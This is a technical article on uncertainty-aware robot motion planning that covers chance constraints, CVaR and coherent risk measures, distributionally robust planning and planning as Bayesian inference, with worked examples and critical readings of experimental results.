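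Planning times this long rule out quick reactions, so Dai and colleagues also trained models to predict the collision probability directly. For training data, they used Monte Carlo to estimate this probability at 60,000 random arm positions per scene, with 100,000 samples for each position. Gaussian process regression took almost two and a half hours to train on part of the data and was slightly less accurate than a random forest, which took 18 seconds. A neural network was the most accurate and made planning much faster. Its mean squared error on held-out positions was 0.0013, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. That is several times the 0.5 per cent collision probability each waypoint would be allowed under an even split over twenty waypoints. The errors may be much smaller where the risk is close to zero, but an average over all positions doesn't show this, and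 a planner that relies on the network needs accurate values there. The network must also be retrained for each new scene.

### From a neural detector to a driving constraint

In these experiments the engineers set the noise levels themselves. A self-driving car has to estimate the uncertainty of each object it detects, and that uncertainty changes with distance and visibility. Li and colleagues built a complete pipeline from a neural detector to a chance constraint and tested it in the driving simulator CARLA.

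The detector, Bayesian Point-RCNN, receives a cloud of points from a laser scanner and outputs a box for each car, described by seven numbers for position, size and orientation. The epistemic uncertainty comes from Monte Carlo dropout, as the variance of the boxes over several runs. For the aleatoric uncertainty, an additional output λ predicts the logarithm of the noise variance. During training, a prediction with error e costs

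½ exp(−λ) e² + ½ λ

A large λ reduces the penalty for a large error but adds a penalty of its own, and the sum of the two is lowest when exp(λ) equals the squared error, e². So the network learns to predict a large variance where its errors tend to be large.

The program adds the two variances. If each kind of uncertainty contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 m to a car's sideways position, the total standard deviation is 0.141 m, as for the obstacle beside the lane. Uncertainty about the car's width, length and orientation increases it. The planner, PU-RRT, puts the result into the four-edge formula, adds up the probabilities for all detected cars and keeps a node of its tree only if the sum is below 5 per cent. For the car with a standard deviation of 0.141 m, this limit requires a margin of 0.23 m. When choosing where to extend the tree and which path to drive, PU-RRT weighs risk against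 travel time. If it finds no acceptable path, it starts a fallback manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe state.

As it should, the detector's uncertainty rose with distance and as other vehicles hid more of the target, and classification was less certain where the boxes were less accurate. Li and colleagues note, however, that no public data set contains the true uncertainty of a detection. The variance could rise in the right places and still be too small everywhere, which would make the margin too small as well.

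The experiments compared PU-RRT with a CC-RRT that assumes the same uncertainty for every car, and with CL-RRT, which treats the detected boxes as exact. Each planner ran 100 trials at several moments in two traffic scenes. The table shows one moment from each scene.

| Scene | Planner | Trials with a path to the goal within the risk limit | Average calculated risk per waypoint | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
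| Lane changes in dense traffic | PU-RRT | 53% | 0.80% | 39.3 m |
| | CC-RRT | 24% | 0.12% | 47.2 m |
| | CL-RRT | 53% | 1.49% | 36.9 m |
| Left turn without traffic lights | PU-RRT | 99% | 0.63% | 20.6 m |
| | CC-RRT | 89% | 0.47% | 21.0 m |
| | CL-RRT | 82% | 0.88% | 20.7 m |

PU-RRT estimates the uncertainty separately for each car, which let it take shorter paths than CC-RRT and reach the goal more often at these moments. At two later moments in the lane-change scene, CC-RRT reached the goal slightly more often, in 100 per cent of trials against 98 and 99 per cent for PU-RRT. The comparison also depends on the fixed uncertainty used for CC-RRT, since a smaller value would have made CC-RRT less cautious. The published success rates are also inconsistent, because in several rows more trials have a collision-free path to the goal than have a collision-free path of any kind. Li and colleagues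 report no planning times.

The risk figures are calculated with the same formula that PU-RRT uses to plan, not by counting actual collisions, and they apply to single waypoints. In the lane-change scene, PU-RRT's paths had about 30 waypoints, with an average risk of 0.8 per cent and a highest risk of about 2.4 per cent. By the inequality for whole trajectories, the total risk of such a path is between about 2.4 and 24 per cent. The lower end is more plausible if the detection errors persist along the path, but the 5 per cent limit at each waypoint does not determine where in this range the total falls.

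Another weakness is that PU-RRT discards detections with high classification uncertainty as probably false. Li and colleagues motivate their work with the fatal accident of an Uber test vehicle in Arizona, whose software classified the victim as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. These changes are a sign of high uncertainty, so PU-RRT's filter could remove such a person from the map. The chance constraint also cannot protect anyone the detector misses altogether, because it only covers objects that have a box.

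### Planning with learned uncertainty in belief state-cost space

A planner can also learn how uncertain the results of the robot's own actions are, then choose actions with more predictable results. *Terminal Matters* (Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas, 2026) tests one such planner, KiTe, on parking a car and pushing objects across a table. A toy truck, for example, may slide neatly when pushed from one side but roll away when pushed from another.

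KiTe builds a search tree in belief state-cost space, where each node contains a belief (a mean and a covariance) and the cost accumulated to reach it. It first searches for any path that reaches the goal and has at least a 95 per cent probability of being collision-free at each moment. The cost of that path becomes an upper limit. KiTe then removes nodes that exceed the limit, searches for a lower-cost path, and lowers the limit each time it finds one. Zhong and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions on the motion, the noise and the costs, the path's cost approaches the lowest achievable value as the search continues.

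The cost includes a term for the quality of the final belief. Let d be the distance from the final mean to the centre of a round goal region, v the sum of the final variances and r the radius of the region. Then

P(reaching the goal) ≥ 1 − (d² + v) / r²

The bound holds because d² + v is the expected squared distance from the centre, which must be large if the distance often exceeds r. For a goal radius of 0.5 m, a mean position 0.1 m off centre and a standard deviation of 0.1 m in each of two directions, the lower bound on the probability of success is 88 per cent. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, it falls to 64 per cent. For normal distributions the actual probabilities are above 99.9 and about 94 per cent, so the bound is a poor estimate of the success rate. It can still justify choosing a longer path that ends with less uncertainty.

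In the parking task, Zhong and colleagues fitted the noise to the differences between a simple car model and a more detailed simulator. They marked one of two parking spaces as preferred and gave each method 30 seconds to plan. KiTe chose the preferred space in 99.5 per cent of its plans, while the other methods chose it in 68.5 per cent. KiTe also had the highest success rate when the simulator executed the plans. Of its two main parts, planning with beliefs reduced collisions, and the term for the final belief helped the car reach the goal.

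For the pushing task, a neural network learned from up to 1,000 random pushes per object. For each push, it predicts the object's average movement and a variance for each component of that movement. KiTe again had the highest success rates in simulation and with a real robot, although the real test had only 20 problems per object, with one run each. The method plans all the pushes in advance, without using measurements made along the way. Its separate variances also cannot represent errors that occur together, such as a slide to the left that always comes with a clockwise turn.

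The learned variance is mainly aleatoric, so it does not reliably show when a push is unlike any in the training data. Zhong and colleagues found that this matters when data are scarce. With fewer than about 400 pushes, the best results came from a rival method that steers the search away from actions with high epistemic uncertainty. KiTe did better only after the network had been trained on enough pushes to estimate their variance well.

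## Weighing how bad the worst outcomes are

A chance constraint ignores severity, so it can lead a planner to choose the more dangerous of two paths. Suppose a vehicle has a 1 per cent chance of a collision on each path. In a collision on the first path, it would brush a pallet at walking pace, and in a collision on the second, it would hit a person at full speed. Both paths meet a limit of 1 per cent, so a planner that minimises travel time will take the second path if that path is slightly faster.

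To account for severity, a designer assigns a cost to each outcome and then summarises the distribution of costs in one number. The usual choice is the mean, but it can be low despite a rare disaster if most runs have low costs. Planning for the worst case can be too cautious. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) points out that a car that had to rule out every crash could not leave its garage.

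### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let Z be the cost of a run and q a small fraction, such as 10 per cent. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that a run exceeds with probability at most q:

VaR(q) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ q }

A chance constraint is a limit on this number, because P(Z > 0) ≤ q holds exactly when VaR(q) ≤ 0. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes:

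CVaR(q) = (1/q) ∫ VaR(r) dr, with r running from 0 to q

Suppose a robot has two routes to its goal. The short route has a 95 per cent chance of costing 10 and a 5 per cent chance of costing 100. The long route always costs 16.

| Measure | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.5 | 16 | short |
| VaR at 10% | 10 | 16 | short |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | 55 | 16 | long |
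| Worst case | 100 | 16 | long |

Half of the worst 10 per cent of runs are high-cost and half are ordinary, so the CVaR is (100 + 10) / 2 = 55. If the high cost were 1,000 instead of 100, the CVaR would rise to 505 and the VaR would stay at 10. The choice of route also depends on q. For any q of at least 5 per cent, the short route's CVaR is 10 + 4.5/q, which is above 16 when q is below 75 per cent.

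Planners often use an equivalent formula that does not require the VaR in advance:

CVaR(q) = min over η of { η + E[max(Z − η, 0)] / q }

In the example, the formula reaches its minimum of 10 + 4.5/0.1 = 55 at η = 10. A program can search for η and the plan at the same time and estimate the expectation from simulated runs.

When errors are normally distributed, replacing a chance constraint with a CVaR constraint changes the margin little. For the vehicle beside the obstacle, a chance constraint of 1 per cent required a margin of 0.33 m. If the cost is the depth of the overlap with the obstacle, and the CVaR over the worst 1 per cent must not exceed zero, the margin is 0.38 m, or 2.67 standard deviations. A chance constraint of 0.4 per cent would require the same margin. CVaR makes more difference where rare outcomes are far worse than a normal distribution predicts, or where the cost rises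 steeply with speed.

A plan that meets a CVaR limit on the overlap also meets the chance constraint for the same q, but it can still lead to a collision. If half of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes are overlaps of 1 cm and the other half are gaps of 3 cm, their average is a gap of 1 cm, so the plan passes despite a 5 per cent chance of a collision.

### Conditions for a sensible measure

Majumdar and Pavone ask which properties any measure of a robot's risk should have. They imagine a certification agency that makes the owner deposit money before a robot starts work, to cover the damage it may cause. The measure of risk is the size of the deposit. They propose six conditions:

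- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 100 raises the deposit by exactly 100, because the owner will have to pay it in any case.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit, so a change of currency makes no difference.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.
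- Comonotone additivity: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum, because neither robot offsets the other.
- Law invariance: two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit, whichever events cause those costs.

The first four conditions define a coherent risk measure, a term from finance. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a risk measure should satisfy all six. The mean, the worst case and CVaR do, but two popular measures do not.

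The mean cost plus its variance is a risk measure that violates monotonicity, the requirement that a controller whose cost is never higher than another's should not be rated riskier. Suppose controller A has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and controller B has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same situations. A's cost is never higher than B's, yet A is rated riskier, at 3.75 against 3.44, because its costs vary more.

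Value at risk (VaR) violates subadditivity, meaning that the VaR of a combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4 per cent chance of causing damage of 100. At the 5 per cent level, the VaR of each robot is zero, but the chance that at least one causes damage is 7.8 per cent, so the VaR of the pair is 100.

Coherent measures also offer some protection against wrong probabilities, because each equals the highest mean cost over some set of alternative distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as the original does. With q = 10 per cent, the chance of the high-cost outcome on the short route can rise from 5 to 50 per cent, which gives a mean of 55, equal to the CVaR.

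Majumdar and Pavone question whether every condition should apply to every task. A humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target. Since it cannot do these tasks separately, the sum of a deposit for each has no clear meaning.

CVaR can also give contradictory answers when decisions are made in several stages. Suppose a robot accepts a plan if the CVaR over the worst two thirds of outcomes is at most 3. A coin flip will decide whether it faces a guaranteed cost of 3 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 4. Both options have a CVaR of 3, so the robot would accept either one after the flip. Before the flip, however, the whole plan has a CVaR of 3.375, so the robot rejects it. Applying CVaR separately at each stage removes the contradiction, but Majumdar and Pavone concede that the resulting nested number is harder to interpret than a single average over the worst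 runs.

### CVaR in simulated tasks

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) tested CVaR on a simulated robot arm that had to insert a box into a bookcase slot. The slot left 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, but the camera's initial estimate of the slot's position had a standard deviation of 12 mm. At each step, the controller generated 64 candidate movements and simulated each for 16 possible slots drawn from its belief. A movement's score combined its mean cost, the CVaR of the cost and a large penalty if the CVaR of the safety violation was above zero. A violation meant too little clearance or too much force.

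Enwerem and colleagues ran 11 trials for each of three values of q. They treat the worst 50 per cent as roughly risk-neutral. They also tested a chance-constrained baseline that checked safety only at the mean of the belief, so it did not measure how many of the possible slots would lead to contact.

| | CVaR, worst 50% | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 5% | Chance-constrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
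| Successful insertions | 55% | 73% | 82% | 50% |
| Trials with contact | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest contact force | 1,118 N | 0 N | 0 N | 1 N |
| Computing time per step | 1.17 s | 1.17 s | 1.19 s | 1.21 s |

The robot succeeded more often when its controller was more cautious, probably because a collision often ended the attempt. But the evidence is limited. The rates of 55 and 82 per cent correspond to six and nine successes out of 11, and two equally good controllers would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Eleven trials without contact are compatible with a true contact rate of up to 24 per cent. The baseline's 50 per cent success rate does not match any whole number of successes out of 11.

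Computing the CVaR took almost no time compared with the simulations, which all four controllers had to run. But the program took 1.2 seconds per step, which is about 24 times too slow for a controller that must act every 50 milliseconds. Its theoretical guarantee would also last only one second at the required rate, because with q = 5 per cent the union bound guarantees nothing after 20 successive plans.

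Another weakness of CVaR is that estimating it reliably takes many samples. With 16 samples, the "worst 5 per cent" is a single one. *RCSP* (2026), which describes a planner for robots among moving obstacles, warns against relying on the single worst sample, because one extreme or noisy future can then make a robot brake or take a long detour. Averaging several bad samples reduces this problem, but getting ten samples in the worst 5 per cent requires 200 in total. *Sample-efficient risk-aware trajectory optimization leveraging maximum mean discrepancy* (Sharma, 2026) reports driving simulations with only two samples, in which the CVaR estimate changed sharply from one step to the next, and the car often got stuck behind an obstacle and eventually hit it. Sharma's alternative measure, which uses the whole distribution of constraint violations, gave steadier estimates.

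*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) reports a larger comparison of mean-based and CVaR planning, with four simulated tasks and 500 episodes. In a laser-tag task, the rewards in the danger zones average zero, so avoiding them does not improve the average that a mean-based planner optimizes. Switching one planner to CVaR cut the CVaR of its total cost by 97 per cent. An improvement is expected because the planner was built to reduce a similar quantity, but the CVaR planners also had fewer dangerous encounters in all four tasks.

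### Risk over outcomes and risk over hypotheses

A 1 per cent collision probability can describe two different situations. Suppose a company places a delivery robot in a randomly chosen building for 100 runs. The robot may have a 1 per cent chance of slipping into a wall on each run, whatever the building. Or it may be unable to detect glass doors and collide on every run in the 1 per cent of buildings that have one on its route.

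| 100 runs in one building | Slipping | Glass doors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of collisions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one collision | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 collisions | practically 0 | 1% |
| CVaR of the number of collisions, worst 1% | 4.4 | 100 |

Slipping is a risk over outcomes and comes from aleatoric uncertainty. The glass door is a risk over hypotheses about which kind of building the robot is in, and comes from epistemic uncertainty. No measure applied to a single run can distinguish them, because both give a 1 per cent chance of collision on that run. They also need different remedies, because one slow test run is enough to find out whether there is a glass door on the route but reveals almost nothing about slipping.

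*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a CVaR for the hypotheses alone. The program averages over chance outcomes within each hypothesis, then averages the results over the worst share of hypotheses. For 100 runs and the worst 1 per cent of buildings, this gives one collision for slipping and 100 for glass doors. The hypotheses can also be about what people want, and risk-averse reward learning then protects against wrong guesses about their preferences.

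*Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Partially Known Environments* (Barbosa, Lacerda and colleagues, 2021) applies CVaR to a hazard that the robot maps as it goes, such as a gas leak. A Gaussian process predicts the concentration at each place from the readings so far. Because the prediction is a normal distribution, its CVaR over the worst 5 per cent is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. If the limit is 50 units, a corridor near earlier readings, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 3, is acceptable because its CVaR is 46. An unexplored corridor has a lower mean of 30, but its standard deviation of 15 raises its CVaR to 61, which is over the limit.

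The planner multiplies the length of the unexplored corridor by a factor that grows exponentially with the excess over the limit. With a growth rate of 0.1 per unit, each metre at this level counts as three. The robot will still take the corridor if the detour is more than three times as long. New readings change the map, so the robot has to replan on the way.

### Planning against bad luck and bad hypotheses together

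A Bayes-adaptive planner treats its belief as part of the state, so it can plan for how future observations will change that belief. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises the CVaR of the total return at level q for such a planner, and shows that this is equivalent to a game against an adversary that can make any sequence of events up to 1/q times as likely. With q = 5 per cent, the limit is 20 times, so the adversary could, for example, make a bad hypothesis four times as likely and bad luck under that hypothesis five times as likely. A policy that does well in this game is therefore cautious about both.

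A betting experiment by Rigter and colleagues shows why a planner should not replace its belief with an average model. A player starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds. The average chance of winning a round is 10 in 11, but the belief puts most of its weight on games that the player nearly always wins or nearly always loses. The chance of losing all six rounds is one in 1.8 million under the average model but 1.9 per cent under the full belief, because a player who has lost once is probably in a game that they nearly always lose. Rigter and colleagues tested both approaches with CVaR over the worst 3 per cent. In the worst 3 per cent of games, the player who planned with the average model ended with nothing, while the player who used the full belief ended with 9.98 units.

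In their other experiment, a car crosses a town with four types of road whose travel times are unknown in advance. It receives 80 points for arriving and loses points for the time taken. Each planner drove 2,000 episodes, each with new road conditions.

| Planner | Mean return | Mean of the worst 20% | Mean of the worst 3% | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based, full belief | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 | 74 s per episode |
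| CVaR over the worst 20%, average model | 36.6 | 20.4 | 4.2 | 97 s in advance |
| CVaR over the worst 20%, full belief | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 205 s per episode |
| CVaR over the worst 3%, full belief | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 | 256 s per episode |

The most cautious planner quadrupled the mean return in the worst 3 per cent of episodes, but its average return was two fifths lower than the mean-based planner's and it needed more than three times the computation. The CVaR planner with the average model lost a quarter of the average return and did no better in the worst 20 per cent of episodes than the mean-based planner. With CVaR over the worst 3 per cent, it did much better, reaching a return of 20.7 in those episodes. Rigter and colleagues planned only ten steps ahead, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

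### When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

The planners described so far rely on a single belief, whereas a distributionally robust planner considers a set of plausible distributions, called an ambiguity set, and plans for the worst one.

A simple ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. If the gap between the vehicle and the obstacle has mean m and standard deviation s, the probability of a collision is at most s² / (s² + m²). A limit of δ then requires

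m ≥ s × √((1 − δ) / δ)

For δ = 1 per cent, the factor is 9.95, so the vehicle's margin rises from 0.33 m to 1.41 m. The vehicle's side would have to stay within 0.69 m of the lane centre instead of 1.77 m.

Other planners use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. The ambiguity set contains all distributions within a chosen radius of an estimate, and the radius can shrink as data accumulate. Even a radius of 1 cm allows the worst 1 per cent of outcomes to shift by a metre, which would raise the vehicle's margin under the CVaR limit from 0.38 m to 1.38 m. Averaging squared distances instead gives long shifts more weight and cuts the increase to 0.1 m. According to *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026), planners typically combine Wasserstein sets with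 CVaR because CVaR is coherent and practical to compute.

*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein set with squared distances to limit the collision probability at each step. Its planner learns the set from samples of the robot's starting state and motion noise, then grows a search tree. Along each branch, the set's radius can increase at every step by a factor that depends on how strongly the robot's motion amplifies small differences. For a simulated tractor with a trailer, this factor is 1.21, so the radius could grow about 28-million-fold over 90 steps, and no plan would meet the collision limit. The planner therefore picks a promising node, simulates the robot's motion up to that point, learns a new, smaller set from the results and starts another tree there.

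With this relearning, the planner succeeded in all 20 trials of each of its five benchmark problems, and its plans caused no collisions in 5,000 simulated runs. It solved none of the problems without relearning. The comparison planner, ε-RandUP-RRT, follows 1,000 random particles and keeps a padded region around them clear of obstacles. It solved three of the problems at least some of the time.

| Problem | Success, robust | Success, particles | Planning time, robust | Planning time, particles | Plan length, robust | Plan length, particles |
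|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a maze | 100% | 85% | 1.6 s | 31.3 s | 68 steps | 60 steps |
| Unicycle robot in a maze | 100% | 80% | 2.2 s | 9.6 s | 37 steps | 26 steps |
| Double integrator (six dimensions) | 100% | 100% | 1.3 s | 2.0 s | 49 steps | 63 steps |

The robust plans were 13 and 44 per cent longer than the particle planner's in the mazes and 22 per cent shorter in the third problem. Robustness alone may not explain these differences, because the particle planner is also cautious and uses a different search. The robust method needed less computation here because it follows a handful of representative points instead of 1,000 particles, although planning for the tractor and trailer still took 56 seconds on average. Its guarantee depends on independent noise samples and a reliable bound on how the robot's motion amplifies differences. Figueiredo and colleagues also warn that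 the number of samples needed rises rapidly with the number of dimensions, and they tested no more than six dimensions.

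## Choosing a motion by Bayesian inference

The planners described so far use Bayes' rule to estimate where things are, and then search for a motion separately. Planning as inference applies Bayes' rule to the choice of motion itself. The hypotheses are the possible trajectories, and the evidence is a set of conditions the designer wants to be true, such as the robot reaching its goal and touching nothing on the way.

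Write τ for a whole trajectory. The prior p(τ) favours smooth trajectories before the planner takes any obstacles into account. Each goal or constraint then adds a likelihood exp(−C(τ)), where the cost C is zero if the trajectory meets the condition and grows as it departs from it. Bayes' rule gives

p(τ | all conditions hold) ∝ p(τ) × exp(−C₁(τ)) × exp(−C₂(τ)) × …

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of the prior and the likelihood into a sum of costs, where −log p(τ) is the cost of departing from the prior. The most probable trajectory has the lowest total cost, so finding it is an ordinary optimisation problem. The probabilistic form is still useful because it lets the planner use fast algorithms from state estimation or sample several different trajectories from the posterior.

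### GPMP2 step by step

*Continuous-time Gaussian process motion planning via probabilistic inference* (Mukadam, Dong and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to robot arms. Its planner, GPMP2, uses a GP as its prior, with time as input and the arm's joint angles and velocities as output. In this prior, acceleration is random noise around zero, so without obstacles the most probable trajectory is a straight line through configuration space at constant speed. GPMP2 includes the start and goal as observations with very small variances.

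The program stores the trajectory as a few support states, 11 in most of the experiments. Under this prior, the state at any time between them depends only on the two nearest support states, so the program can compute extra states with little work and check them for collisions too.

To calculate the obstacle cost, the program covers the arm with spheres and looks up each sphere's distance d from the nearest surface in a precomputed map. If d is greater than a safety distance ε, the cost is zero. Otherwise it is

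C = ½ ((ε − d) / σ)²

where σ is a weight that the designer chooses. A smaller σ makes the planner avoid obstacles more strongly.

A factor graph shows which states each term of the product depends on. A smoothness term connects two consecutive support states, and an obstacle term depends on one support state or on two neighbouring ones. Since all the costs are squares, finding the most probable trajectory is a least-squares problem. GPMP2 starts from the straight line, even if it runs through an obstacle. It replaces the obstacle terms with linear approximations, then solves the resulting equations for a better trajectory, and repeats these two steps until the total cost hardly falls. Each round is fast because each term involves only neighbouring states, which leaves nearly all entries in the matrix of these equations zero.

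A single state shows the effect of the weight. Suppose the straight line passes 5 cm inside an obstacle, the prior allows sideways deviations with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the safety distance is 0.2 m. The obstacle term then acts like a measurement, with standard deviation σ, that the robot should be 0.25 m to the side. Combining the prior and this measurement by their precisions, as in the obstacle example at the start, gives a shift of 0.24 m for σ = 0.02 m, which leaves a clearance of 0.19 m. With σ = 0.3 m, the shift is only 2.5 cm, and the most probable trajectory still runs through the obstacle. Mukadam and colleagues show such a case, in which an arm hits the top of a shelf because σ is too large.

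The comparison of GPMP2 with other planners used 24 problems for a WAM arm and 198 for the right arm of a PR2 robot. Both arms have seven joints. Every planner had up to ten seconds per problem. The times in the table are averages over successful runs.

| Planner | Type | Success, WAM | Time, WAM | Success, PR2 | Time, PR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPMP2, 11 support states | inference | 91.7% | 0.12 s | 79.3% | 0.11 s |
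| GPMP2, 101 or 61 support states | inference | 100% | 0.38 s | 78.8% | 0.20 s |
| GPMP, its predecessor | gradient descent | 95.8% | 0.30 s | 36.9% | 1.70 s |
| TrajOpt, 101 or 61 states | optimisation | 91.7% | 0.31 s | 68.7% | 0.96 s |
| TrajOpt, 11 states | optimisation | 20.8% | 0.03 s | 77.8% | 0.19 s |
| CHOMP | gradient descent | 75.0% | 0.70 s | 59.1% | 2.38 s |
| RRT-Connect | random sampling | 91.7% | 1.87 s | 82.3% | 3.02 s |
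| LBKPIECE | random sampling | 62.5% | 6.89 s | 33.8% | 7.12 s |

GPMP2 has a clear advantage in speed but only a small one in success. On the PR2 problems, GPMP2 with 11 support states solved about three more problems than TrajOpt with 11 states and six fewer than RRT-Connect, which took 27 times as long. Mukadam and colleagues tuned each planner for each set of problems. Whenever GPMP2 failed, it was stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the path lowers the cost, although a path on the other side of the obstacle might be free. GPMP2 also cannot enforce hard constraints, because joint limits and obstacles only add to the cost.

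The factor graph makes replanning faster still. If the goal changes halfway through a movement, only the terms near the end of the trajectory change, so an incremental version can reuse the rest of the calculation. On the WAM arm, it took 8 milliseconds, compared with 66 for planning again from scratch, and solved all 72 test problems. On the PR2, it took 6 milliseconds instead of 27, but its success rate was 67 per cent instead of 89. Most of its failures occurred when the new goal was far from the old one.

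### Reaching plans that the prior makes unlikely

A Gaussian prior can keep a planner from finding an emergency manoeuvre. If a car has been cruising, hard braking is far from its previous plan, so a sampling planner may never draw it. *Bayesian Inferential Motion Planning Using Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Vaziri, Askari and Fang, 2025) replaces the Gaussian with Student's t-distribution, which gives extreme values more probability. A value more than four scale units above the centre has a probability of 0.003 per cent under a Gaussian, but 1.4 per cent under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

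The planner simulates 50 possible futures of the car over the next two seconds. It then treats the designer's wishes as sensor readings, as if the car had measured that it is on the reference path and violates no constraints. An update like the one in the Kalman filter shifts all 50 futures towards these readings. The difference from the Gaussian version is that the random draws now include some sharp braking and steering, while the formula for the gain stays the same.

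In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the Gaussian planner left the road twice and exceeded its control limits most of the time. In a sudden traffic jam, it braked too weakly and hit another car. The heavy-tailed planner stayed on the road and avoided a collision in both scenarios. These two examples come without statistics from repeated trials. Vaziri and colleagues also kept all other settings equal, so the experiments don't show whether a Gaussian with a larger variance would have braked in time. The planner also risks a collision because it outputs the average of its samples. If half of them pass a pallet on the left and half on the right, the average leads into the pallet.

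### Inference over policies

Inference over trajectories can also go wrong when outcomes are partly random, because conditioning on a good result in effect assumes good luck. Suppose one route always costs 2, while another costs 0 or 6 with equal probability, or 3 on average. A planner that weights each possible outcome by exp(−cost) gives the first route a weight of 0.135 and the second an average weight of 0.501. It therefore puts 79 per cent of the posterior on the second route, despite its higher average cost.

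*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) avoids this by treating the policy as the unknown quantity. The program averages each policy's return over all random outcomes before taking the exponential. In the example, the certain route now gets 73 per cent. A policy drawn from this posterior also makes the same choice whenever the robot returns to the same state.

Multiplying all rewards by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the posterior. In Tolpin's blackjack experiment, making the rewards 100 times larger reduced the average loss per game from 0.19 to 0.12 of the stake, while the best possible strategy loses 0.06. Smaller rewards worked better in a route-planning problem with flat tyres, where dividing them by five raised the success rate from 29 to 44 per cent in one instance. The original rewards had produced a posterior so sharply peaked that training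 often ended with a poor policy.

Tolpin considers the dependence on reward scale meaningful because a large difference in reward expresses a strong preference. The experiments used small discrete problems without robots, and neither policy inference nor Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards randomness, consistently did better. Averaging over outcomes also does not limit how bad the worst ones can be. In one course-scheduling problem, the worst 5 per cent of runs had a mean return of −176 with policy inference and −97 with Soft Actor-Critic.

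### Why the posterior is not a probability of safety

If the size of the rewards determines the posterior, a posterior of 98 per cent for a motion cannot mean that the motion is 98 per cent safe. Suppose a vehicle can pass a pallet on the left at a cost of 1 or on the right at a cost of 3, and both paths have the same prior probability. The posterior probability of the left path is

exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)) = 0.88

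The table shows how this number responds to different changes.

| Change | Cost on the left | Cost on the right | Posterior of the original left path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| The designer doubles all cost weights | 2 | 6 | 0.98 |
| The planner considers a second, equally good path on the left | 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.47 |
| A new obstacle blocks both paths and adds 100 to each cost | 101 | 103 | 0.88 |

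The first two changes alter the posterior even though the world stays the same. The new obstacle makes a collision certain on either path but does not change the posterior, because the posterior only compares the available motions with each other.

The same applies to the individual terms. In GPMP2, exp(−C) is called the collision-free likelihood. The settings for the WAM arm were a safety distance of 0.2 m and σ = 0.02 m, which give a sphere 15 cm from the nearest surface a likelihood of 0.04, even though the sphere is clear of the obstacle and the program treats the positions of both as exact. Checking ten such states along the path instead of one reduces the likelihood to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, because the terms are multiplied. The weight σ does not represent sensor error, so a better camera would not change it.

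Using the real probability of avoiding a collision as the likelihood would hardly influence the choice of motion. If the left path has a collision probability of 1 per cent and the right path one of 10 per cent, the likelihoods are 0.99 and 0.90, and with equal priors the left path's posterior is only 0.52. A planner that draws from this posterior would take the path with ten times the risk almost half the time. Steep artificial cost functions steer the planner away from obstacles more effectively, but the engineer still has to calculate the resulting motion's collision probability separately to find out whether it meets a limit of 1 per cent.

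### A learned policy as the prior

Smoothness is a poor description of many tasks, such as taking a mug off a shelf. *BayesFP* (Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos, 2026) uses a trained policy as the prior instead. It works with diffusion and flow-matching policies, which refine random noise into actions as SmolVLA does. The policy defines a distribution over trajectories, and BayesFP multiplies it by exp(−bJ(τ)), where J is a cost specified after training and b sets its strength. In the experiments, J penalises points on the robot's body that enter an obstacle.

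BayesFP refines several candidate trajectories, called particles, at once. At every step, each particle moves according to the policy and also gets a push towards lower cost. The push alone would produce the wrong distribution, so each particle has a weight that corrects for the error. Resampling replaces particles of low weight with copies of better ones, and the program then selects a trajectory according to the weights. In a test with a cylindrical obstacle, using more than four particles helped little, but Sirigiri and colleagues recommend at least eight for real robots and for obstacles with inward corners.

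The experiments compared the full method with the unmodified policy and with the push alone. The policies include two VLA policies, GR00T-N1.6 from NVIDIA and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. The table gives the share of runs with a collision for the first four tasks and the share of time steps with a collision for the π0.5 tasks.

| Policy and task | Collisions: policy alone | Collisions: push only | Collisions: BayesFP | Success: policy alone | Success: push only | Success: BayesFP |
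|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, moving a can | 30% | 2% | 0% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Diffusion Policy, handover between two arms | 94% | 4% | 4% | 12% | 38% | 56% |
| GR00T-N1.6, cylinder | 100% | 2% | 0% | 58% | 72% | 84% |
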